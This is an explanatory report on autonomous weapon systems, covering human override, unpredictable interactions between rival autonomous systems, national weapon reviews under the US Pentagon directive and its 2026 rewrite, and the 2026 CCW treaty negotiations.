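# Human override and the predictability of autonomous weapons that interact with other autonomous systems

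## What autonomous weapons, human override and weapon reviews are

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. Navies and armies have had such weapons for decades, chiefly to shoot down incoming missiles when a crew has no time to aim. Because any weapon can malfunction, states build in ways for a person to stop it. They also test it and review its legality before fielding it. Both safeguards are less reliable when an autonomous weapon encounters other autonomous systems. If those systems belong to an adversary, the weapon's owner has usually had no chance to test the weapon against them.

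### How an autonomous weapon selects a target

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict. Its October 2025 position paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, describes what happens after a person activates an autonomous weapon. Sensors measure something in the surroundings, such as heat, movement, shape, speed, weight, sound or radio signals. The weapon compares the reading with a "target profile", a generalised description of the kind of thing to attack, such as the radar signature, speed and heading of a type of military vehicle. If the reading matches, the weapon applies force. The person who activated it has therefore chosen a category of target, and will probably not know in advance which object will trigger a strike, or exactly when and where.

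Nothing in that sequence requires artificial intelligence, and weapons that work this way are already in service. A close-in weapon system is a rapid-firing gun, usually on a warship, whose radar tracks incoming missiles and aims the gun at them in the last seconds before impact. An active protection system defends a tank by firing a small interceptor at an approaching rocket. A loitering munition circles over an area, then dives on a target and explodes. Some models can find the target themselves, while others wait for an operator to choose it. The ICRC also counts mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons. Their sensor input is the pressure of a foot or a wheel, and their target profile is little more than a minimum weight.

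A drone that navigates by itself is not an autonomous weapon if a person chooses what it attacks, and neither is software that recommends targets to a human commander. Other cases are harder because they depend on what counts as choosing a target. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the US Department of Defense directive that governs American programmes but excludes mines, classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if the operator picks a particular formation of enemy tanks, even if the missile finds its own way there, and as autonomous if the operator specifies a model of tank and lets the weapon look for examples.

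States drew much the same line in September 2026, when their Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) adopted a working characterisation of lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). The group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty under which states discuss autonomous weapons and decide by consensus. According to a United Nations transcript, the group's chair explained that the characterisation depends on what a system "is capable of", regardless of what its designers intended. On that reading, a drone with an autonomous mode counts even if its owner bought it to fly by remote control. Six months earlier, the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, had noted that no agreed international definition existed.

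According to the ICRC, militaries today typically use autonomous weapons against objects, such as missiles and other projectiles, radars and warships. They mostly use them where no civilians are present, or put up barriers to keep civilians out. Many of the weapons are fixed in place, and a human operator who can intervene supervises almost all of them in real time. Mines are the major exception because armies laid them with far fewer restrictions. The harm to civilians led most states to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997.

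The ICRC gives no figures for this description, and the study it cites for supervised ship and vehicle defences dates from 2015. The ICRC also says practice is changing, with militaries investing in offensive loitering munitions, swarms and weapons that can attack a wider range of targets. The description probably fits the weapons of past decades better than those now in development.

### Approval, supervision and override

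How much a person can do after activation varies widely. Some weapons need human approval before each attack, so the operator selects the target and the weapon then attacks it. The Congressional Research Service uses the common label "human in the loop" for these weapons, which are not autonomous in the sense above. In supervised operation, or "human on the loop", the weapon acts by itself while a person watches, and the attack goes ahead unless that person stops it.

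A weapon may also operate with no link to anyone who could intervene, because the enemy is jamming its radio, it is deep under water, or its designers never gave it a receiver. The Congressional Research Service lists the ability to operate where communications are poor or absent as a main military reason for wanting autonomous weapons, so militaries have the strongest reason to use them where people are least able to stop them.

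There is no sharp line between these arrangements. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) treats autonomy as a spectrum of capabilities, and a single weapon can move along it within one mission. For example, a supervised drone that loses its signal becomes unsupervised unless its designers have programmed it to stop. A weapon is not autonomous just because it lacks a communications link. Many guided missiles cannot be recalled after launch, but a person chose their targets.

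Human override is a built-in means for a person to cancel an attack, or to suspend or deactivate the weapon, after activation. The Department of Defense includes it in the definition of a supervised weapon, whose operator must be able to end an engagement, including when the weapon fails, "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". A stop button meets this condition only if the operator notices the problem, believes it is real and acts in time. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite reasons to doubt it, makes it harder for the operator to believe there is a problem.

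A weapon with self-deactivation disables or destroys itself without a human command when a set condition is met, such as the end of a time limit or the loss of its link. The ICRC wants such mechanisms in any weapon that its user cannot monitor and switch off in time. An earlier draft of the experts' text, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), was looser. Under it, states were to ensure timely deactivation "and/or" a self-destruct or self-deactivation mechanism, which would have let a state provide one without the other. They are poor substitutes for each other, because a timer limits how long a faulty weapon stays dangerous but does not detect the fault, and the weapon can still hit the wrong target before the time limit ends.

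### Malfunctions, unforeseen situations and interaction effects

Override matters when a weapon does something its users did not want. This can happen for different reasons, which discussions of autonomous weapons often do not distinguish between. The Department of Defense uses the single word "failure" for coding errors, jamming, decoys, operators' mistakes and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield". This may be sensible for a policy on reducing risk, but it obscures the different remedies these problems require.

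A weapon malfunctions when it does not work as designed. For example, a software error might keep a ship's gun tracking after it has destroyed an incoming missile, causing it to fire on a friendly helicopter that crosses the same patch of sky. Engineers can test the weapon against its specification, so they have some chance of finding the error before the weapon enters service, and they can repair it once they find it.

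A weapon can also work as designed in a situation that nobody foresaw. The ICRC gives the example of an autonomous weapon that attacks utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over. Civilians fleeing the fighting may drive trucks of a similar shape. If the planners did not think of them, the weapon matches their trucks to its target profile and strikes, even though every component is working. The users needed a narrower target profile, a smaller area or a shorter period of operation, but testing would have revealed this only if the testers had thought of the refugees.

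An interaction effect is behaviour that two or more systems produce by acting on each other and that none of them shows when tested alone. Suppose two rival states patrol a strait with autonomous boats. One state's boats turn towards any vessel that speeds up nearby, and the other's speed up whenever a vessel turns towards them. Both fleets patrol their home waters without incident. When they meet, each manoeuvre causes another until the boats are close enough to trigger their self-defence rules. Neither fleet has malfunctioned, and an operator watching either one might see only normal readings until the first shot. Neither state could have predicted the clash without knowing how the other's boats would respond, and navies usually keep such information secret.

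The ICRC lists unforeseen interactions with other weapons, including the enemy's, among the dangers to civilians from autonomous weapons. Such interactions can also occur among weapons on the same side. The ICRC warns that the commander of a complex swarm, a large group of weapons that coordinate with each other, may be able to forecast its behaviour only as a set of probabilities.

Any of these causes can lead to an unintended engagement, the use of force against something that operators or commanders did not mean to attack. Predictability is how well those responsible for a weapon can anticipate its behaviour and effects in given circumstances. These causes also show that it depends on the surroundings as much as on the weapon. A gun that is highly predictable against missiles over open sea may be much less predictable beside a busy airport, or when facing an autonomous system its makers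 have never encountered.

### The law on attacks, weapon reviews and state responsibility

International humanitarian law (IHL) governs conduct in armed conflict, whatever the technology. Under the rule of distinction, one of its basic rules on attacks, parties may attack only combatants and military objectives, not civilians or civilian objects. Tanks, warships and military radars are military objectives by nature. Other objects become military objectives only through their use, location or purpose, and can lose that status within hours. For example, a civilian vehicle may be attacked while it carries soldiers to the front, but not once it returns to civilian use. A fixed target profile therefore works far better for warships than for requisitioned buses, whose status can change.

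Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. The commander has to judge this before the attack, based on what is reasonably foreseeable. Both the harm and the advantage depend on the time and place of the strike, which the user of an autonomous weapon does not fix.

The rule on precautions obliges attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets and minimize civilian harm. If they learn during an attack that the target is civilian, or that the civilian harm would be disproportionate, they must do what they feasibly can to cancel or suspend it. The ICRC reads this duty as requiring designers to make autonomous weapons that a user can monitor and deactivate in time. It adds that users are not excused because their weapon is too fast for anyone to stop.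 The law may require a slower weapon if using one would have been feasible and would have allowed a person to prevent the harm.

These duties fall on people, who must carry out most of them early when they use an autonomous weapon. In the ICRC's view, an attack begins when the weapon is activated, so a commander must be satisfied beforehand that every strike it might make would be lawful, across the whole area and for as long as it stays active. Some disagree that an attack begins then, but under any reading of the rules a commander cannot leave the legal judgement to the machine. The less predictable the weapon is, the less a commander can say about its lawfulness before activating it.

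A weapon review is a state's own legal examination of a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires the treaty's parties to conduct these reviews. Some important military powers, including Turkey and the United States, have not joined the treaty, but US Department of Defense policy requires legal reviews of autonomous weapons. Reviewers consider the weapon in its normal or expected use, so they need a reasonable idea of how it will behave in that use.

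State responsibility is the set of rules that determine when a state has committed an international wrong and what it then owes. It is separate from the criminal guilt of a commander or operator. A claim against a state requires both attribution, meaning that the conduct legally counts as the state's own act, and a breach of an obligation. By December 2025, the GGE on LAWS had provisionally agreed that states and individuals remain responsible for their decisions about these weapons, since nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. That principle does not settle what follows when an encounter between two states' weapons causes harm that neither state decided on.

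### Where states disagree

The CCW talks have not settled what to do about this. In November 2026, states gave the experts two more years to draft an instrument and put off deciding whether it will be binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

One view is that existing law, national testing and built-in override are enough. Russia took roughly this position in September at a preparatory meeting of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Its delegate said that each state should decide what form human control takes. Others want a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and requires that a person be able to intervene in the rest. Austria called for treaty negotiations at the same meeting, and the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026)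 lists what such a treaty should contain. A third view is that states must agree on how their autonomous systems behave towards each other, because each state can test and supervise only its own weapons. People who hold this view may support or oppose a ban.

The choice between these views depends on four questions. Can a human stop a malfunctioning weapon in time? Can anyone know before use how interacting systems will behave? How much can a national weapon review establish? Which state is responsible for the harm when autonomous systems malfunction or interact?

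## The view that existing law, national testing and built-in override are enough

Governments that hold this view accept that autonomous weapons can fail, but argue that the law already covers the harm and that the state building a weapon is best placed to prevent it. Russia defended this position at the CCW meeting in September 2026. According to the United Nations' automatic transcript, its delegate called IHL "fully applicable" to weapons that use AI and saw no "convincing arguments" for further restrictions or bans. The delegate agreed that human control helps to ensure compliance with the law, but wanted states to decide its "specific forms and methods".

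The United States takes a more qualified position. It does not support a ban, but at the same meeting its delegate asked for more time to work out how existing IHL rules apply to these weapons and when states should review a weapon again after modifying it. The delegate also proposed that states voluntarily share how they carry out their obligations. The United States in effect accepts that existing law needs explaining, but would leave each state to apply it. India similarly wanted a forum for comparing national practice, and it warned against stigmatizing new technology.

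### The case for leaving safeguards to states

The legal argument is that a commander who activates an autonomous weapon has the same duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution as one who orders an artillery strike. If the commander cannot meet those duties when using the weapon in a given place, using it there is already unlawful. A new treaty would then either repeat the existing rules or forbid some attacks that are lawful today.

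A second argument is that no single safeguard suits every weapon. In an August 2018 paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the US government argued that "there is not a fixed, one-size-fits-all level of human judgment" for every context. The right level could differ between weapons, kinds of warfare, and even functions of the same weapon. A stop button makes sense on a ship's gun with a crew beside it, but a torpedo running deep under water may have no link through which anyone could stop it. A treaty requiring a permanent radio link would force designers to give some weapons a transmitter that the enemy could detect, jam or try to take over.

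Supporters also expect autonomy to reduce civilian harm. Another US paper, from March 2018, argued that automated targeting can let weapons "strike military objectives more accurately and with less risk of collateral damage". Russia's delegate made much the same claim. A weapon that recognises a rocket launcher and steers itself to it might replace a barrage across the whole field where the launcher is hidden. If so, more civilians would die under a broad ban.

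Finally, states have their own reasons to build working safeguards, since a malfunctioning weapon endangers its own side first. They also worry about falling behind. The Congressional Research Service notes that American officials have said the United States may be "compelled to develop" lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do.

The point about variety seems the strongest of these on override. The humanitarian argument depends on the weapon working as intended, and a weapon could be more accurate on average and still cause a rare, serious accident when it meets an unfamiliar system. Self-interest protects a state's own troops better than it protects foreign civilians. The legal argument is incomplete because IHL sets out what a commander's attack must achieve but gives engineers little guidance on which tests to run or what should happen when a radio link fails, so national rules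 have to supply that. Russia's delegate did not describe any such rules, so the view is easiest to assess through the American ones.

### How the US directive works

The most detailed public scheme is Directive 3000.09, the American policy on autonomy in weapons. It sets conditions for building and using autonomous weapons but does not ban any. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the directive in November 2012, and the Pentagon revised it in January 2023. Michael Horowitz, whose office handled the policy, told reporters that the revision was "not a major policy change" and that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). A follow-up article by Breaking Defense found that the text had grown from 15 pages to 24 without adding any major new limits on development.

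The directive aims to make failures that could cause unintended engagements less likely and less harmful. Besides the coding errors and jamming mentioned earlier, the Department of Defense lists poor communications, faulty interaction between people and machines, cyber-attacks and enemy tampering with the supply chain. Most of this list dates from 2012, judging by the Federation of American Scientists' quotation from the original text. Its breadth is useful because a contractor cannot dismiss jamming or a confusing display as outside its responsibility. However, the directive requires only that the risk of unintended engagements fall to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". It gives no figure, so officials must decide what is acceptable for each weapon.

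The testing rules apply to every weapon the directive covers, however the Pentagon buys it. Testers check the hardware and software, then try the weapon in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. When developers change the software, testers must confirm that critical safety features have not been weakened. They must also look for new operating states, which are new combinations of conditions the system can be in. A change in how the weapon moves from one state to another may require them to test the whole system again. The military service that owns the weapon must also watch for changes in the weapon's surroundings that call for more testing. If a weapon uses AI, testers must also check whether engineers can quickly reprogram it with new data.

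Another rule requires a weapon to complete its engagements within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing. Suppose a commander sends a loitering munition to attack launchers in one valley within half an hour. When the time is up, the munition must break off or ask whether to continue, and if jamming has cut its link, it can only break off. The rule does not help if the munition mistakes a school bus in the valley for a launcher before the time is up.

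Operators must also have clear procedures for switching a weapon's functions on and off, and a display that shows the system's status. A separate principle for military AI, which the Pentagon adopted in 2020, calls for the ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". Together these provisions fall just short of a general requirement for human override, because the directive also permits autonomous weapons that are not supervised. The directive does not explain how an operator would deactivate a weapon that is out of contact. In that case the limits on time and area may be the only safeguard still working.

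Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part at both stages. The third official is the under secretary for research at the first stage and the under secretary for acquisition at the second. Before development, the officials check that the design leaves room for human judgement, accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets, and comes with a test plan. Before fielding, they check the test results, operator training and deactivation controls, and that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. Lawyers review the weapon at both stages. A substantial change to its algorithms, missions, targets, surroundings or expected enemy countermeasures can trigger a new round of approval.

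Four groups of weapons do not need this senior approval:

- Semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode.
- Supervised weapons that defend a staffed base, or a vehicle, ship or aircraft with people on board, against sudden or massed attacks. They may select only objects as targets, not people.
- Supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and other uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again by selecting only objects.
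- Autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects.

These weapons still go through testing and legal review. The deputy secretary can waive senior approval for other weapons "in cases of urgent military need". According to the Congressional Research Service, the Pentagon must now notify Congress of any waiver. It must also report to the congressional defence committees every year until the end of 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. These requirements give lawmakers some check on the scheme, but they give other states little evidence of how American weapons behave.

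### What the directive requires on encounters with other systems

Two of the testing rules are relevant to interaction. Testers must show that a weapon works against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures", and they must analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior". The second phrase could cover interaction effects, but the directive does not define it or specifically require tests against other autonomous systems, whether American, allied or hostile. A programme could plausibly meet the second rule by studying one weapon by itself, or a swarm of identical copies.

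Testing against countermeasures only partly fills this gap. A countermeasure is an enemy's deliberate attempt to defeat a weapon, such as releasing a decoy, and a test team can imitate it. The rival patrol boats in the earlier example were not trying to defeat each other. To reproduce their encounter, American testers would need the rival's software or a good guess at how it responds.

The directive also has officials approve one weapon system at a time, so two American weapons could each pass every test and then interact for the first time in battle. The directive does not cover unarmed vehicles, although a reconnaissance drone could set off another system's defences by flying towards it.

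The exemptions widen the gap. A supervised weapon that defends an uncrewed boat needs no senior approval if it selects only objects, and an enemy's uncrewed boat is an object. The boats in the strait would probably qualify, even though they are among the weapons most likely to meet an adversary's autonomous systems. There is a reasonable argument for the exemption, since crews and bases need fast defences, a person is watching, and the weapon does not target people. But supervision does not make up for the missing review if neither operator notices the problem before the first shot.

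The Pentagon is trying to get some of these defences into service faster. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a directive on counter-drone weapons in early October 2026. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a spokesperson for the US counter-drone task force, who said it would not put up with "a slow-moving bureaucracy" while the threat itself moves quickly. A "corrected copy" followed in November, aimed at the lengthy approval processes for buying and fielding such weapons (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Speed is valuable when an enemy keeps changing its drones, but it could also leave testers less time to find out how a defence behaves against drones that react to it.

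### The order to rewrite the directive

President Donald Trump ordered an update to Directive 3000.09 on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defense secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to complete it and required annual reviews after that.

The memorandum directs national security agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI, which is in tension with its instruction to ensure that their AI is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed", which fits human override well. Its definition of robustness includes maintaining a level of performance "outside intended operating conditions". If the new directive applied that definition to weapons, testers would have a reason to look beyond the situations they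 expect. The memorandum still requires testing, and its public text does not order the Pentagon to remove override. A classified annex was also due within 90 days.

The Pentagon does not appear to have published the new directive by early December, three months after the deadline. The rewrite was still pending on 24 July, when Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued for updating the definitions instead of replacing them. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, covered the department's plans for autonomy on 2 December without mentioning a new directive, though the Pentagon could have issued one internally. The law requires the secretary to notify the congressional defence committees of any change within 30 days, so they might learn of one before the public does. For now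 the 2023 text is the best public guide to American policy, and there is no good basis for predicting what the rewrite will change.

*Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that the Pentagon should treat targeting software as a weapon system in its own right, which would widen the directive's scope. This software combines sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike. The change could matter when autonomous weapons interact, because one program may direct many weapons, and reviewing each weapon separately could miss a fault they share.

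The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. Vincent reports it should reach initial operating capability by October 2027. A single headquarters might make it easier to test American systems together, but the mission statement Vincent quotes is mostly about building large numbers of uncrewed systems quickly and cheaply.

Some members of Congress worry that a quick rewrite will weaken the safeguards. On 12 June the Office of Senator Gallego (2026) sent Hegseth a letter with six questions. Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, asked how the Pentagon would prevent friendly fire under a revised directive, and what would offset the risks if the revision shortened testing or limited human judgement. He also raised the possibility that an adversary might manipulate a hastily fielded American weapon into killing allied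 troops or civilians, in the hope that the host country would restrict or close American bases. Ordinary testing for malfunctions could miss this danger. Gallego asked whether the Pentagon had assessed it, and whether the Pentagon briefs allies about autonomous weapons in or passing through their territory. He requested answers by 26 June, but it is unclear whether Hegseth replied.

The Senate Armed Services Committee went further and proposed to write safeguards into law. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes the committee's draft of the annual defence bill, finished on 10 June. Under the draft, operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon and to intervene or terminate its operation. Weapons would have to include fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control, give their controllers adequate monitoring data, and record how they selected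 targets. The Pentagon would run a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The repository could be especially useful for studying interaction, since two systems may nearly clash many times before either fires.

The Senate draft would also write the directive's review process into law, making the process harder for a future secretary to drop. The House committee's version is sparser and leaves more to the Pentagon. Liang considered the Senate provisions' prospects uncertain. In autumn 2026 the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to include strong safeguards in the bill (*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*).

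A national policy is easy to change, which supporters of this view may count as a strength. India's delegate told the CCW that rules need to keep pace with rapidly changing technology, and an annual review can update them faster than a treaty conference can. But other states cannot count on a safeguard that one government can rewrite or waive. A testing rule also does little without people to carry it out. According to Liang, the Pentagon's 2026 budget request would cut the proposed budget of its operational testing office by two-thirds. The Senate draft relies on that office to ensure that autonomous weapons work as expected against adaptive adversaries.

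### Who can switch off a deployed model

National control also raises the question of who within a country can stop a system. In January 2026 Hegseth told the Pentagon to require AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using them in fully autonomous weapons or for domestic mass surveillance. In February and March the Pentagon responded with what Liang calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company.

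For autonomous weapons, the dispute is partly about who decides whether a model is reliable enough. A vendor knows how it trained the model and may have seen it fail in ways that a weapon's testers have not. The military knows the mission, the enemy and the rest of the weapon, and its commanders are responsible for the attack. A government may reasonably not want a private company to veto lawful operations. But allowing "any lawful use" does not settle whether a model is reliable enough, because whether an attack is lawful depends partly on how predictably the weapon behaves.

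The June memorandum strongly favors the government. It requires national security agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that American forces depend on. Companies may not materially modify such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. The wording leaves some doubt about whether that approval could also permit a vendor to disable a system. Agencies must, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against these policies, but can grant exceptions of up to a year.

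There are good safety reasons for this rule. Hackers can target a vendor's remote switch, and a defensive weapon that shuts down during an attack can get its crew killed. But if a vendor discovers a dangerous fault in a model that many weapons share, it may be unable to shut the model down and would have to persuade the government to act. The rule leaves the operator's own override in place but removes one possible backup, so more depends on the military noticing a fault itself and being able to stop every affected weapon.

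### Voluntary commitments among allies

American allies have made similar promises about override. NATO's principles for the responsible use of AI, which the alliance adopted in 2021 and kept when it revised its AI strategy in 2024, call for the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that show unintended behaviour. The US State Department's November 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy contains a similar safeguard. Both closely follow the Pentagon's 2020 principle, and neither is legally binding. By November 2024, 58 states had endorsed the declaration, and the Congressional Research Service still gave that count in March 2026.

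Britain's 2022 policy on military AI is less strict about override. It rules out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement", but that involvement can mean setting a weapon's limits in advance instead of supervising it in real time. A British weapon could therefore comply even if nobody could stop it after launch. All three commitments concern what a state does with its own systems, and none requires a state to let others check that its override works.

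## The view that unpredictable weapons must be banned and human intervention required by treaty

Supporters of a treaty think that safeguards a government can rewrite or waive are too weak for weapons whose users do not know what the weapons will hit. The ICRC, Austria, Pakistan, Human Rights Watch and the international campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots hold this view. By September 2026, 70 of the CCW's 128 parties wanted to start negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). Negotiations have not started because the CCW decides by consensus and Russia and the United States object.

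### Judging every strike in advance

The user of an autonomous weapon does not know which target it will hit, or when. The ICRC therefore holds that the user must judge every possible strike in advance, allowing for all reasonably foreseeable changes between activation and impact.

This assessment becomes harder as the number of possible strikes grows. Suppose a commander sends a radar-attacking munition over an empty stretch of desert for ten minutes. The commander can study recent images, find the few radars in the area and check what surrounds them. If the same munition spends a whole day over a port city, it might find an air-defence radar, a civilian harbour radar, or a military radar that its crew has moved beside a hospital since that morning. Nobody could assess all of those strikes in advance. The ICRC therefore argues that the assessment is possible only under strict constraints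 on the weapon and its surroundings.

Tight limits on time and area do not help if the commander cannot tell how the weapon will respond to what it finds. The ICRC is especially concerned about machine learning that changes how a weapon functions after it is activated. If the user cannot understand, predict or explain what such a weapon does, the ICRC considers it potentially indiscriminate by nature, and IHL already prohibits indiscriminate weapons.

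Pakistan's delegate said on 2 September that a person can judge a weapon's anticipated effects only if its behaviour can be anticipated, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The delegate added that this judgement is meaningful only if the weapon then consistently behaves as anticipated, and called these two qualities predictability and reliability. Pakistan also wanted weapons to be traceable and explainable, so that investigators could establish afterwards what had happened.

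A critic could object that no commander can vouch for every possible strike with any weapon. An artillery officer does not know exactly where each shell will land, and the law does not require certainty. The ICRC partly meets this objection by asking only about changes that are reasonably foreseeable. Shells also scatter around a target that somebody chose, while an autonomous weapon may mistakenly choose something else several kilometres away. The argument seems convincing for weapons that search large areas or stay active for a long time. It is much weaker for a ship's gun that fires only at incoming missiles over open sea, because the possible strikes are few.

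The argument alone does not show that states need a treaty, since each state could apply existing law on its own. The ICRC replies that developers and users need to know where the limits are, and that practice is loosening while states debate them. Austria's delegate made a similar point to the United Nations preparatory meeting in September, warning against "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations".

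### What the ICRC wants in a treaty

The ICRC proposes two bans. One would cover unpredictable autonomous weapons, whose functioning and effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain. The other would cover weapons designed or used to target people. For all remaining autonomous weapons, it wants these restrictions:

- Users may attack only military objectives by nature.
- Each use has limits on its duration, area and scale.
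- Users may operate the weapon only where there are no civilians or civilian objects.
- A person supervises the weapon and can intervene and deactivate it in time, or, where necessary, it destroys or neutralizes itself.

The last item partly addresses the worry that a treaty would force designers to put a vulnerable radio link in every weapon, since a torpedo that nobody can contact could comply with a timer.

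The main argument for banning autonomous weapons that target people is that a person's legal status can change quickly. A soldier who is wounded or surrendering is protected from attack, and in its August 2026 working paper the ICRC finds it hard to envisage realistic combat in which an autonomous weapon could reliably respect that protection. Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots want the same ban, partly because they fear that biased software would misidentify some groups more often than others. Human Rights Watch also wants an explicit ban on weapons that inherently lack meaningful human control. It noted that the CCW drafts listed measures for keeping control but did not prohibit weapons that lacked them.

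The ICRC supports its case by pointing out that states banned certain exploding bullets in 1868 and blinding laser weapons in 1995, before armies had used either widely. The comparison is imperfect, because navies already depend on autonomous defences against missiles and would not give them up. The ICRC's proposal allows for this by restricting most autonomous weapons instead of banning them, which makes it closer to the early rules on landmines. Most states later decided those rules were too weak and replaced them with a ban on anti-personnel mines.

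The proposed restrictions would do little about interaction effects. The two fleets of patrol boats in the strait could satisfy all of them, because each boat is a military objective by nature, the area is limited, the navies could keep civilian ships out, and operators are watching. Only the ban on unpredictable weapons might apply. Each navy could argue that it understands its own boats, so the ban would cover them only if a weapon's "effects" include what happens when an adversary's system reacts to it, which the ICRC's proposed wording leaves unclear. If they do, the ban could rule out many weapons that navies would want to use against a capable enemy, and few of their governments would accept it.

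### China's test for unacceptable weapons

China has proposed a much narrower ban. Its 2022 working paper for the CCW distinguished acceptable from unacceptable autonomous weapons and listed five characteristics of the unacceptable ones. They carry a lethal payload, operate without human intervention or control throughout the task, and cannot be terminated once started. They also kill regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets, and can learn from their surroundings and develop capabilities beyond what people expected. Acceptable weapons always remain under human control, and people can suspend them at any time.

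China's definition most naturally means that a weapon must have all five characteristics to be unacceptable. On that reading, the ban would prohibit almost no weapons. A loitering munition that hunts for military radars and has no radio receiver is lethal, unsupervised and impossible to recall, but the definition would not cover it because it distinguishes between targets and does not learn. The definition would cover a weapon that kills regardless of its target, but such a weapon is already illegal.

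The ban would be much broader if it applied to every weapon that a person cannot stop. It would then include that munition and any torpedo that chooses its own target and cannot receive a signal. But it would still not cover the most common problem with override, which is that a person can stop the weapon in principle but is too late in practice. For example, it would allow a gun that has a stop button but fires two seconds after detecting a target, and a drone with a radio link that the enemy is jamming.

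Many weapons would fit neither of China's categories. An operator can terminate a drone that loses contact for part of its mission, but cannot suspend it "at any time". China would have to say which category it would put such weapons in before anyone could judge how strict its proposal is. Its delegate did not raise the termination test in brief remarks to the experts on 3 September or at the preparatory meeting the following week. On 3 September the delegate said only that China still had concerns about specific paragraphs, according to the United Nations transcript.

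### Predictability and deactivation in the CCW drafts

The CCW's experts worked on a shared draft, known as the rolling text, from 2024 until September 2026. It followed a two-tier approach of banning some autonomous weapons and restricting the design and use of others. In November 2025, 42 parties, including Austria, France, Germany and Pakistan, declared in *Working paper* (2025), by Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland, that the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations.

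The UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2026), lists the main versions that followed. Two ideas in them are directly relevant to malfunction and interaction: that people can deactivate a weapon, and that they can predict what it will do.

| Version | Deactivation | Predictability |
|---|---|---|
| Rolling text, 18 December 2025 | States "should" ensure timely deactivation "and/or" a self-destruct, self-deactivation or self-neutralization mechanism | Ban on use if nobody can anticipate and limit the effects of an attack as IHL requires; states "should" ensure that those responsible can adequately anticipate and control the effects |
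| Rolling text of 5 June and draft report of 7 July 2026 | Ability to deactivate or neutralize the weapon | The same ban, plus a requirement that weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable |
| Final report, adopted on 4 September 2026 | Not among the reported deletions | No reference to predictability, reliability, traceability or explainability; people must be able to understand the weapon's use and anticipated effects |

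The December text used mandatory language to ban the use of weapons with unforeseeable effects (Box III, paragraph 2), but it listed deactivation among several measures that states "should" take (paragraph 7). A state could therefore have built a weapon with no override and no timer without breaking any prohibition in the text, as long as its users could anticipate and limit the effects.

An earlier version of the text asked states to ensure that a weapon's effects were "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to those responsible for using it. That wording was gone by December, and Human Rights Watch called for its return. By the summer, it had returned in a new form that applied to how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets.

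The summer text also included deactivation. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement of 1 September, listed the ability to deactivate or neutralize a weapon among the parts of paragraph 36 that states should keep. But the summer text no longer included December's restriction to military objects, and the ICRC asked for a similar limit to be restored.

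In August the chair suggested removing the word "adequate", which some delegations found ambiguous, from the predictability requirement. The chair also suggested extending the requirement from a weapon's operation to its effects. That extension could have mattered a great deal for weapons that interact with other autonomous systems, because engineers may be able to predict exactly how their own boat turns and accelerates but not how an encounter with another navy's boats will end.

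Russia objected on 2 September that it did not understand what predictability, traceability and explainability meant or how states would apply them, though it offered to help define them. Australia accepted the clause but said one difficulty was that the terms have separate technical meanings, according to another United Nations transcript. The United States criticized the ban on weapons with unforeseeable effects. Its delegate said it could work with the ideas of anticipating and limiting effects, but that the paragraph was unclear and duplicated existing prohibitions.

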